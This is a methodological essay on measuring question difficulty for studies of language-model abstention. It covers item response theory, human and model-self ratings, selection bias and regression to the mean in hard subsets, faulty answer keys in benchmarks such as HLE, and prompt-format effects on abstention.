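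| | Easy question, b = −1 | Medium question, b = 0 | Hard question, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, θ = −1 | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| Middling model, θ = 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Strong model, θ = 2 | 95% | 88% | 50% |

The table shows why a raw pass rate can mislead. If only weak models attempted the easy question and only strong models attempted the hard one, both questions would have a pass rate of 50%. Item response theory can distinguish their difficulty, provided that both groups of models also attempted some of the same questions.

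Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer this method to a plain failure rate because a question's difficulty should depend on the ability of the models that fail it. In the one-parameter version, though, that advantage mostly disappears when every model attempts every question equally often. Once the abilities are fixed, the estimate of b depends only on the total number of correct answers. If the three models in the table each tried a question ten times and gave 16 or 17 correct answers between them, the estimate would be close to 0, whichever models those answers came from. Ranking questions by b therefore gives the same order as ranking them by failure rate. The method still provides a scale that a researcher can use to predict how often a model of a given ability will succeed.

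For multiple-choice questions, researchers can add a guessing parameter, which keeps the chance of success at or above the rate for random guessing. With four options, the weak model's chance on the hard question would be about 29% instead of 5%.

Good estimates take a lot of data. Wang warns that random variation between runs makes item response theory unreliable when there is little data. For most of their 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models up to 32 times each per question. The models had 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and were chosen to cover a wide range of ability. Sun and colleagues also checked that the estimates were stable when they left out one model at a time. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead used existing leaderboard results for more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. Its difficulty scores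 also worked for models outside that pool, since the accuracy of Qwen3 models fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

A study of abstention could reuse the difficulty estimates that Sun and colleagues have published. But they converted each benchmark's difficulties to its own scale from 0 to 1, and Kordi and colleagues also fitted each dataset separately. A question scored 0.5 on one benchmark can therefore be much harder than a question scored 0.5 on another. Researchers can use these scores to rank questions within a benchmark, but not to show that two benchmarks are equally hard.

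The one-parameter model also assumes that the same questions are hard for all language models. A language model trained on unusually many medical texts may easily answer a medical question that most of the pool gets wrong, and the question's difficulty score will then be wrong for that model.

### Human ratings and structural measures

People can rate questions before any model has answered them, and their ratings don't share the models' chance errors. But what is hard for people often differs from what is hard for models.

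Kordi and colleagues compared their item response theory scores with school grade levels, expert ratings and other human measures, and found that most of the correlations were close to zero. Agreement is better in some areas, such as competition mathematics, where *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and models' average accuracy. Models tended to fail more often on problems that people rated harder, but there were many exceptions.

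*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) suggests that the mismatch arises partly because beginner questions are as hard as expert ones for a model that knows nothing about the topic. On its French trivia questions, models' average accuracy fell from 60% at beginner level to 48% at expert level. But on the topics they knew least about, models stayed close to random guessing at every level, while five French speakers got gradually worse as the level rose.

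Structural measures are properties of the question or its solution, such as the number of reasoning steps. They take little effort to compute, and a researcher who writes the questions can vary the number of steps while keeping the subject and format the same, as a study of abstention on logical proofs does. But a measure that works on one benchmark may not work on another. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 on the harder problems in MATH. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Researchers who use a structural measure should first check that forced accuracy falls as the measure rises.

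### Does abstention rise with human difficulty?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including two versions of GPT-4. Their five benchmarks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting text. For each, they found a measure that matched people's expectations of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They converted this measure to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scored 35, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" (*acknowledgements*) scored 97. They sorted the models' responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

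Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so the human scale captured something that made questions hard for the models. Avoidance generally did not rise with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found only "a few pockets of correlation", all weak, including for the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off. On the hardest questions, the models mostly gave more wrong answers.

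This is evidence against the claim that models abstain more on the harder questions within a benchmark, but it comes from old models, and none of the sample prompts offers the option to abstain. The avoidant category is also broader than abstention, since it includes ethical refusals and text that isn't an answer, which the earliest models often produced. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared, so any relationship with difficulty would be hard to detect. The model in *REIN* did abstain more on harder problems, so training can probably produce the relationship that Zhou and colleagues mostly failed to find.

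In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give examples of four later models (o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) giving wrong answers to questions from the hardest 1% instead of declining. They call the examples anecdotal and don't include abstention rates for easy and hard questions, so the follow-up isn't a replication.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models graded other models' answers to 3,800 medical questions. They could mark an answer as "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge it, so they were abstaining from grading an answer, which is a different task from answering the question. The physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and Philipp and colleagues averaged these ratings to sort the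 questions into four levels.

| Grader | Easiest level | Second level | Third level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 4.73% | 5.97% | 13.74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.65% | 6.99% | 7.50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.71% | 3.57% | 3.62% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.51% | 0.54% | 0.45% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 1.38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

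Physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. The models followed no common pattern. GPT-5 Nano's abstention rate rose with difficulty to 1.38%, but that is only 11 abstentions. It graded five answers to each question, so the 11 could come from as few as three questions. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on harder questions. Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the physicians more closely than any other model, never abstained in 19,000 judgements.

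Physicians abstained more on questions rated harder partly because the same people rated the difficulty and decided whether to abstain. A neurologist who doesn't know much about skin diseases may rate a dermatology question as hard and decline to grade the answers for the same reason. The physicians also disagreed a lot about difficulty, with an agreement score of 0.208, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most questions had only two or three raters. The ratings still carried some information about difficulty for models, since the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models that had answered the questions, fell from 75.9% at the easiest level to 47.3% at the hardest. But ratings this noisy could easily hide a weak relationship between difficulty and the models' abstention.

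### The model's own rating

The cheapest way to score a question's difficulty is to ask a model to rate it. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested how well this works with 38 models and 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, and attempted each problem ten times in separate calls.

| Model's own rating | Accuracy | Share never solved in ten attempts |
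|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models' ratings identified the hardest problems to some extent, but on easier problems they were a poor guide to whether the models would succeed. The overall correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. It may be weak partly because the models were pooled, and different models may use the rating scale differently. The ten attempts were also made at a temperature of zero, so "never solved" may partly reflect models repeating the same wrong answer.

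Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems as slightly easier, by 0.18 points on average (not statistically significant at the 5% level). The study didn't measure abstention, but if models use the same estimates of difficulty to decide whether to abstain, they should abstain more on the hardest problems and at roughly the same rate on the rest.

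Even an accurate rating of this kind would be the wrong thing to hold constant, because it measures the model's confidence, which is a mediator. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses separate prompts to ask the model how confident it is that it would get the question right and what percentage of college-educated people would. The question about other people is closer to a measure of difficulty, although the model's own confidence may influence its answer.

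Models aren't reliable judges of difficulty for others either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) points out that a model that solves a problem easily may not recognise what an average learner finds hard about it. In *Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (2026), which describes a classroom system, a language model labelled each question it wrote as basic, moderate or advanced. Across 730 questions, the correlation between these labels and pupils' success was −0.01. Some questions had only five attempts, so the success rates were noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to hide a strong relationship completely. Anyone using the difficulty ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected from Claude Opus 4.7 to study abstention would first need to check them against forced accuracy.

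### Which measure to use

The tested model's own forced accuracy, meaning its accuracy when it must answer every question, can be used to compare the difficulty of benchmarks. A single run is enough if each benchmark has several hundred questions. Item response theory scores fitted separately for each benchmark won't work because they aren't on a common scale.

The best measure of a question's difficulty relative to others in the same benchmark is the tested model's pass rate over at least ten runs, and preferably twenty, where it isn't allowed to abstain. If that costs too much, pass rates or item response theory scores from a varied pool of other models can serve instead. These miss some of what is hard for the tested model in particular, so they will usually make the relationship between difficulty and abstention look weaker than it is, and adjusting for them will remove less of the confound.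 Human ratings are right only for testing whether models abstain where people would expect them to.

A comparison of models on the same questions should use each model's overall forced accuracy to test whether more accurate models abstain less. If the comparison also separates easy questions from hard ones, it should use the same difficulty scores for every model, taken from a pool that excludes the tested models. If the scores differed by model, the "hard" group would contain different questions for each one, and a difference in abstention might only reflect the different questions.

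## What goes wrong when only the hardest questions are used

Hard questions are useful because abstaining helps mainly on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong, and an easy benchmark has few of those. A model that scores 98% on 500 questions makes only 10 errors. If it abstains on 5 of those 10, its recall (the share of its errors that it avoids by abstaining) is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76%. If it had scored 50%, it would have made 250 errors, and abstaining on half of them would give an interval of about 44% to 56%. A researcher would need 12,500 questions to collect 250 errors from the model that scores 98%.

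High accuracy also limits how much the abstention rate can vary (a ceiling effect). A calibrated model with 98% accuracy and a threshold of 0.6 can abstain on at most 5% of the questions, by the limit of (1 − m)/(1 − t) given earlier. If the abstention rate is 1% with one prompt and 2% with another, the difference is 5 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

Models reach this ceiling on one benchmark after another. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from its main index because models had saturated it. Researchers who study abstention therefore need harder questions, but using only the hardest ones creates other problems.

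### "Hard" means different things in different benchmarks

Researchers usually take the hardest questions available in each subject, but some subjects have much harder questions than others, so tasks with the same difficulty label may not be equally difficult. Bhattacharyya and colleagues classed both HLE science and causal reasoning as "Hard", for example, but GPT answered 8.7% of the science questions correctly and 74.0% of the causal reasoning questions.

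The rules for choosing hard questions also differ. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) accepted a question with an exact written answer only if every model they tested got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The rule for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, is much looser. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept a question if at least one of four model responses was wrong. Artificial Analysis uses an even looser rule for its hard subset of CritPt, a collection of physics problems. It removed only the 30 problems out of 70 that seven leading models had all solved in all five attempts.

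The next table gives the chance that a question survives each rule if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The figures for the HLE rule are for four models and a written answer.

| Chance of success per attempt | HLE rule (all four wrong) | SimpleQA rule (at least one of four wrong) | CritPt rule (at least one of 35 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 34% | 97% |
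| 50% | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| 10% | 66% | 100% | 100% |

A question that models solve half the time would almost certainly get into SimpleQA but probably not into HLE. If a model abstains more on HLE than on SimpleQA, difficulty could be the reason, but a researcher would have to measure the difficulty of both sets to find out.

Filters can also change what kind of question is left. Scale AI, which built *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) with the Center for AI Safety, announced the final set of 2,500 questions on its HLE page in April 2025. Among other changes, it had looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and staff had removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. Such questions often depend on a single fact that the model lacks. In the nine-task comparison, three models abstained far more on factual recall than on reasoning questions that were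 equally hard for them. If models notice missing facts more easily than faulty reasoning, this filter removed some of the questions on which they were most likely to abstain.

### A narrow range can hide the relationship

A researcher who keeps only hard tasks also narrows the range of difficulty, and this weakens any correlation with difficulty. Suppose that tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100% forced accuracy, and that the correlation between accuracy and abstention rate is −0.80. The researcher then keeps only the tasks with accuracy below 30%. If the same straight line describes the relationship throughout, with the same scatter around it, the new correlation is

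r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the original correlation and u is the standard deviation of accuracy in the narrow range divided by its standard deviation in the full range. Here u is 0.3, and the correlation falls to −0.37. A study would need about 10 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.80 at the 5% significance level. For −0.37 it would need about 55.

The model in this example is unchanged, and each extra point of accuracy still goes with the same average fall in abstention, so the slope of the line is worth reporting as well as the correlation. But the slope is harder to estimate from a narrow range. In the nine-task comparison, GPT's accuracy on the four tasks with written answers ranged only from 9% to 22%. The lack of a downward trend among those four tasks is therefore weak evidence that difficulty has no effect.

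The distortion can be worse if the relationship is curved. Zhou and colleagues found that in some of their older models, avoidance rose with difficulty at first and then levelled off. A model of that sort might produce these invented figures:

| Forced accuracy | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 5% | 36% |

Over the whole range of difficulty, the model abstains much more when questions are hard. A test of only the two hardest groups would show it abstaining slightly less as questions get harder. Both findings are correct for the questions used, but the second is a poor guide to how the model behaves on most questions.

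### Choosing questions that a model failed

One way to build a hard subset is to run a model once and keep the questions it gets wrong. This makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half of a test and a 0.3 chance for each question in the harder half. The model is calibrated, so its confidence matches these probabilities. In one run, it will get 60% of the questions right on average. It fails 10% of the easier half and 70% of the harder half, so one in eight of the failed questions is an easier one that it got wrong by bad luck. Its average chance of success on the failed questions is therefore (1/8 × 0.9) + (7/8 × 0.3), or 37.5%.

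| Questions | Accuracy in the first run | Average confidence | Accuracy when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Failed in the first run | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Passed in the first run | 100% | 75% | 75% |

If a researcher compares the model's confidence on the failed questions with its accuracy in the run used to select them, the model appears overconfident by 37.5 percentage points. The gap disappears in a fresh run. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time because luck contributed to the first result.

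The same mistake can make sensible abstention look useless. With a threshold of 0.5, this model abstains on every harder question and answers every easier one. It therefore abstains on 87.5% of the failed questions. If the researcher scores the remaining answers using the first run, selective accuracy is 0%, because the model failed all of these questions in that run. In a fresh run, selective accuracy is 90%.

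The size of the error depends on the rule for choosing questions. If the same model attempted each question four times and questions were chosen by SimpleQA's rule, the model would score about 40% in the runs used to choose them and 45% in a fresh run, a gap of only 5 points. Phan and colleagues tested models on HLE again after the filtering, and none scored zero. They attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

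Even on simple tasks, one failure is weak evidence that a model can't do that kind of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four closely related prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, but on average they got all four prompts right in 85.8% of groups. The gap shows that the errors were spread over many groups. If they had come from a few groups that a model could not do at all, the two figures would have been close.

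Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the questions may still be unusually hard for a model used in the filter. That model may have gaps in its knowledge that other models don't share, and the filter will collect questions that fall into those gaps. Wei and colleagues had written SimpleQA to be hard for GPT-4o, so they checked for this problem by testing Claude models from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, and they concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general.

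That check is weaker than it looks, because Claude abstained on 35.0% of the questions and GPT-4o on only 1.0%. Claude was right on 44.5% of the questions it answered, and GPT-4o on 38.0%. The comparison needed both models' accuracy when forced to answer every question. Claude's would have been above 28.9%, and might have matched or beaten GPT-4o's. The same caution applies to the GPT-4o experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, since the question they used about the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award is also in SimpleQA. SimpleQA was written to be hard for GPT-4o, so the model's results on it may not carry over to factual questions in general.

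### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists have debated a similar pattern in human confidence, known as the hard-easy effect, for decades. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), in *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?*, found that people were overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. The calibrated model above seems to show the same effect, since it looks overconfident by 37.5 points on the questions it failed and underconfident by 25 points on those it passed.

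Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that overconfidence came largely from the way researchers chose questions. People often judge by cues that usually work, such as picking the city with a famous football team when asked which of two German cities is larger. Researchers who want difficult questions tend to pick exceptions, where the cue points to the wrong answer. People's confidence reflects how well the cue works in general, so it's too high for those questions.

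In one study, people answered questions about every pair of 25 cities drawn at random from all the large cities in West Germany. They were right 72% of the time, and their confidence averaged 71%. On general-knowledge questions chosen in the usual way, the same people were right 53% of the time and their confidence averaged 67%, so they were overconfident only on the chosen questions.

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) asked people to compare pairs of American states drawn at random, and still found overconfidence. It was greatest for comparisons of education levels, where people had clear impressions of the states but did little better than chance. Random sampling therefore doesn't always remove overconfidence, and hard subjects can produce it even when no one has selected trick questions.

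In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed many earlier studies and found that overconfidence was close to zero where researchers had sampled questions representatively and clearly higher where the questions had been selected. They also identified two statistical causes of the hard-easy effect. First, overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any chance error that lowers measured accuracy raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. For that reason alone, a plot of overconfidence against accuracy will slope downwards. Second, confidence scales have ends. If a model gets 4% of questions right, its average confidence can be at most 4 points too low but up to 96 points too high, so careless or noisy ratings will look like overconfidence. After allowing for these problems, they found that little of the effect remained.

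For language models, the dispute suggests separating bad luck in the run used to select hard questions from misleading cues in the questions themselves. The effect of bad luck disappears when the model answers again. But a question that fooled several models may have a tempting wrong answer, which a model may give with high confidence every time. The model is then overconfident on such questions, but this doesn't show that it is overconfident on the questions people usually ask.

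Regression to the mean probably explains little of the overconfidence of 20 to 63 points that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found on their hard tasks, because they used whole benchmarks, or samples from them, rather than questions their own models had just failed. The gap is also too large and too consistent to come only from the ends of the scale. Misleading questions and wrong answers in the benchmarks' answer keys could each still explain part of it.

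### Wrong answer keys collect among the hardest questions

When the answer that a benchmark counts as correct (the answer key) is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Any filter that keeps questions models fail will therefore also keep questions with wrong keys.

Suppose 3% of the candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and no model ever gives the answer listed in a wrong key. If models solve 80% of the other questions and a researcher keeps only the questions they fail, the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%. This share grows as models improve, reaching 38% if they solve 95% of the other questions.

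SimpleQA's answer keys are fairly reliable. Wei and colleagues accepted a question only if two people independently reached the same answer, and a third person then answered 1,000 of the questions as a check. From the disagreements, they estimated an error rate of around 3%, mostly from ambiguous questions and conflicting sources. But if a model gets 90% of the sound questions right, faulty ones could still make up about a quarter of its apparent errors. A study that used those errors as its hard subset would have a much higher proportion of faulty questions than SimpleQA as a whole.

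HLE was harder to check because few people can solve its questions. Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, later compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues report lower figures from their own review, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Experts can disagree with a correct answer, so neither figure is an exact error rate.

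In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) examined all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by leading models and a final review by their own experts. They found 668 sound as published, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores. Judging by the size of the accuracy gains, they seem to have changed the question or the answer key for roughly a quarter of the text-only items.

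One of the wrong answer keys was for a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what fraction of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. The published answer was less than 1, because of tiny numerical differences between two ways of running the calculation. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. Under the published key, a model that confidently answered 1 would have counted as wrong and overconfident.

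They tested eight models before and after the corrections, and give full figures for seven of them:

| Measure, range across models | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, questions with a changed question or key | 8% to 20% | 43% to 52% |
| Calibration error, same questions | 59 to 83 | 27 to 47 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 20% to 40% | 29% to 48% |
| Calibration error, all questions | 40 to 73 | 32 to 63 |

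Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. On the full set it fell by only 7 to 10 points, so faulty answer keys explain part of the models' poor calibration on HLE, but well under half of it. The true improvement may be smaller, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they looked for errors and proposed repairs, which may have moved some keys towards the answers that models tend to give.

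Wrong answer keys and badly worded questions can bias a study of abstention in opposite directions. A wrong key makes a question look hard without lowering the model's confidence, so the model answers as usual and the relationship between difficulty and abstention looks weaker than it is. Bad wording can lower confidence as well. When Zhai and colleagues repaired badly worded questions, average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Models may therefore abstain more on such questions, which would create the same false link between difficulty and abstention as the faulty questions in *CARTE*.

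Wrong answer keys also make abstention look less effective. Suppose 100 of 500 hard questions have wrong keys. The model knows the true answers to 150 of the 500, including 50 with wrong keys, and it answers all 150. It abstains on half of the 350 questions it would get wrong, so its true recall is 50%. Scored against the faulty keys, the model would get 400 wrong, and it abstains on only 175 of those. Its measured recall is therefore 44%, and its measured forced accuracy is 20% instead of 30%.

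The errors are also uneven across subjects. Zhai and colleagues found the largest gains from correction in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller gains in chemistry and computer science. A comparison of abstention on HLE physics and HLE chemistry would therefore also involve answer keys that differ in accuracy.

The HLE team has since released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that it cleaned and refined with help from research communities. According to Artificial Analysis, the set has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and 272 of the 1,000 include images. Its scores are not comparable with the ones Artificial Analysis published for the original HLE, as those scores cover only the 2,158 questions without images. The even split lets researchers studying abstention compare missing knowledge with difficult reasoning in one benchmark. The two halves may still differ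 in difficulty, so researchers need to measure forced accuracy on each.

### Hard subsets age

A question is hard only for particular models, and new models arrive every few months. In early 2025, the best score that Phan and colleagues reported on the full HLE was 8%. About a year later, the best of the seven models for which Zhai and colleagues give full figures got 40% of the original text-only questions right. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page with 55.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Tools such as web search make the exam easier, so the last figure overstates the improvement in the model alone, but HLE is no longer the set of near-impossible questions it was at release.

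As models improve, wrong answer keys account for a growing share of their remaining errors. Fable 5.2 missed 25.8% of the questions on HLE, and experts disputed 15.4% of the answer keys. If all the disputed keys were wrong and the model matched none of them, they would account for about 60% of its errors. The real share is probably lower, because some disputed keys are correct and the model may match some of the wrong ones. It is still high enough that researchers should check the keys before treating the model's errors as questions it should have declined.

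Ageing also makes studies harder to compare. If a model abstained on 20% of HLE in 2025 and its successor abstains on 5% in 2026, the successor might be more willing to guess, or it might know more of the answers. Replacing the solved questions causes problems too, because it changes the test. Artificial Analysis cut its factual recall benchmark from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated questions and those it had made public, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Abstention rates won't be comparable either, since the new version has fewer questions that models find easy.

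### Sampling the whole range

To get enough errors to study without throwing away the easy questions, a researcher can sort a large pool of questions into difficulty bands and sample heavily from the bands that contain few questions. In the invented example below, most of the pool is easy for the model.

| Pass rate in the sorting runs | Share of the pool | Questions sampled | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
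| Above 80% | 80% | 200 | 1% |
| 20% to 80% | 15% | 200 | 12% |
| Below 20% | 5% | 200 | 40% |

A simple random sample of 600 questions would contain only about 30 from the hardest band. Sampling 200 from each band gives every abstention rate in the table a margin of error of at most 7 points. It also shows how abstention changes with difficulty, including whether it levels off among the hardest questions.

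Hard questions are over-represented in the sample, so the plain average of the three rates, 17.7%, overstates the model's abstention rate on the pool. Weighting each band by its share of the pool gives 4.6%. A paper should report the rate in each band as well as the weighted total, since two models with the same total can abstain at quite different rates on hard questions.

The runs that sort the questions must be separate from the runs that measure accuracy. With twenty forced runs per question, a researcher could use ten to assign the bands and the other ten to calculate forced accuracy in each band. The abstention condition needs its own runs. If accuracy in the lowest band rises from 5% in the sorting runs to 12% in the measurement runs, 12% is the figure to compare with the model's confidence.

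Someone should also check the answer keys in the hardest band, preferably before seeing which questions the model declined. Checking only the questions that produce surprising results would introduce another kind of selection. Questions that no model solved are a reasonable place to start, since they are the most likely to have wrong keys.

Researchers can use published results to set the difficulty bands when running a model many times would cost too much. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page has per-question results for 19 models on 1,792 questions. Only 39% of the possible results are available, or about seven models per question, so a researcher could separate easy, medium and hard questions but not make finer distinctions. Different questions may also have results from different models, which makes raw pass rates misleading, as in the item response theory example. Using only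 models that attempted nearly all the questions would avoid this problem but leave fewer models.

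## Eliciting and scoring abstention without building in a difficulty effect

Even with well-chosen questions, the prompt or the scoring method can produce what looks like an effect of difficulty. The way a prompt offers abstention can raise the abstention rate far more on some benchmarks than on others. Prompt changes can have large effects, as when Claude's abstention rate on the same mathematics questions rose from 0.6% to 67.0% after it was required to rate its effort first. Several common scores also rise or fall with difficulty even for a model that abstains at random.

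### Answer format can matter more than difficulty

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models the same questions with and without an extra "Unknown" option. They used 500 questions from each of six sets, and every question had a correct answer among its original options. Two of the sets, the computer-generated FLD and the human-written FOLIO, have true/false questions about logic. The other four have four options per question. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, MMLU covers 57 subjects, MedQA comes from medical licensing exams, and ARC is about science.

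Each cell gives forced accuracy followed by the abstention rate with "Unknown" on offer, both in percent.

| Question set | Format | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | true/false | 78.4 / 42.4 | 61.9 / 69.4 | 76.5 / 38.6 |
| FOLIO | true/false | 87.0 / 19.4 | 84.2 / 22.2 | 88.0 / 15.4 |
| LogiQA | four options | 73.4 / 3.6 | 50.6 / 5.6 | 69.7 / 7.4 |
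| MMLU | four options | 89.2 / 1.4 | 76.1 / 2.4 | 90.1 / 1.8 |
| MedQA | four options | 94.2 / 0.6 | 82.8 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 1.0 |
| ARC | four options | 98.4 / 0.2 | 93.8 / 1.0 | 98.8 / 0.2 |

DeepSeek scored higher on FLD than on LogiQA, yet it abstained on 42.4% of FLD and only 3.6% of LogiQA. If difficulty, as measured by forced accuracy, drove abstention, DeepSeek would have abstained more on LogiQA.

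That comparison is a little unfair, because guessing gives 50% on true/false questions and only 25% on questions with four options. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among n options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for k gives 57% for DeepSeek on FLD and 65% on LogiQA, so FLD may be the harder set. FOLIO is a better comparison because it was easier than LogiQA for every model, with or without the correction. By the same calculation, the models knew 68% to 76% of the answers on FOLIO and 34% to 65% on LogiQA. Every model still abstained two to five times as often on FOLIO as on LogiQA.

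Within each format, abstention follows difficulty. All three models abstained more on FLD than on FOLIO, which was easier for them. Among the four-option sets, they abstained most on LogiQA, the hardest, and least on ARC, the easiest. DeepSeek's correlation between accuracy and abstention is close to −1 over the four-option sets but only −0.49 over all six sets. Four points are too few to trust the exact figure, but they show how mixing formats can obscure a relationship that is clear within a single format.

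### What the format tests rule out

The two kinds of question differ in several ways, and Ling and colleagues tested some of them. They replaced the labels True, False and Unknown with the letters A, B and C, so that the logic problems looked like multiple-choice questions. The abstention rate changed by 1.7 percentage points on average and 6.3 at most, so the labels explain very little.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the unrelated word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown"; the rates differed by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means.

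The prompts don't justify such a strong conclusion. When the FLD task had two options, Ling and colleagues instructed the model to decide whether a hypothesis was "true or false". When they added a third option, they also changed the instruction to "true, false, or undetermined", and they kept this wording in the random-word test. The model then had three verdicts and three labels, so it could sensibly match the strange label, "Cerulean", to "undetermined". The four-option prompt had no such wording, only a fifth option labelled "Unknown", which the models rarely chose. This suggests that an extra option is not enough by itself to elicit abstention.

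"Unknown" also means something different in a logic problem. FLD and FOLIO were built with three possible answers, and "Unknown" is correct when the facts neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. Ling and colleagues used only the true and false problems for their main results, but a model that looks for a proof and doesn't find one may still conclude that none exists. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4-nano missed a chain of five facts, wrote that no fact supported a key step, and answered "Unknown", which is more a wrong answer about the problem than a decision not to answer.

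Ling and colleagues prompted the models to explain why they had chosen "Unknown". Between 94.6% and 100% of the explanations cited missing information in the question, and hardly any cited the model's own inability. Ling and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model that had misjudged the logic would also be expected to give such explanations. The models did distinguish problems where "Unknown" was correct from the others, choosing it on 85.1% of the former and 34.5% of the latter.

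A cleaner test would keep the instruction the same and change one thing at a time. For example, a researcher could turn each LogiQA question into a true/false question about one of its options, or add "if the answer cannot be determined, choose Unknown" to the four-option prompt. If abstention on LogiQA rose to the level seen on FOLIO after one of these changes, the researcher would know that change was responsible.

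### Abstention and the number of proof steps

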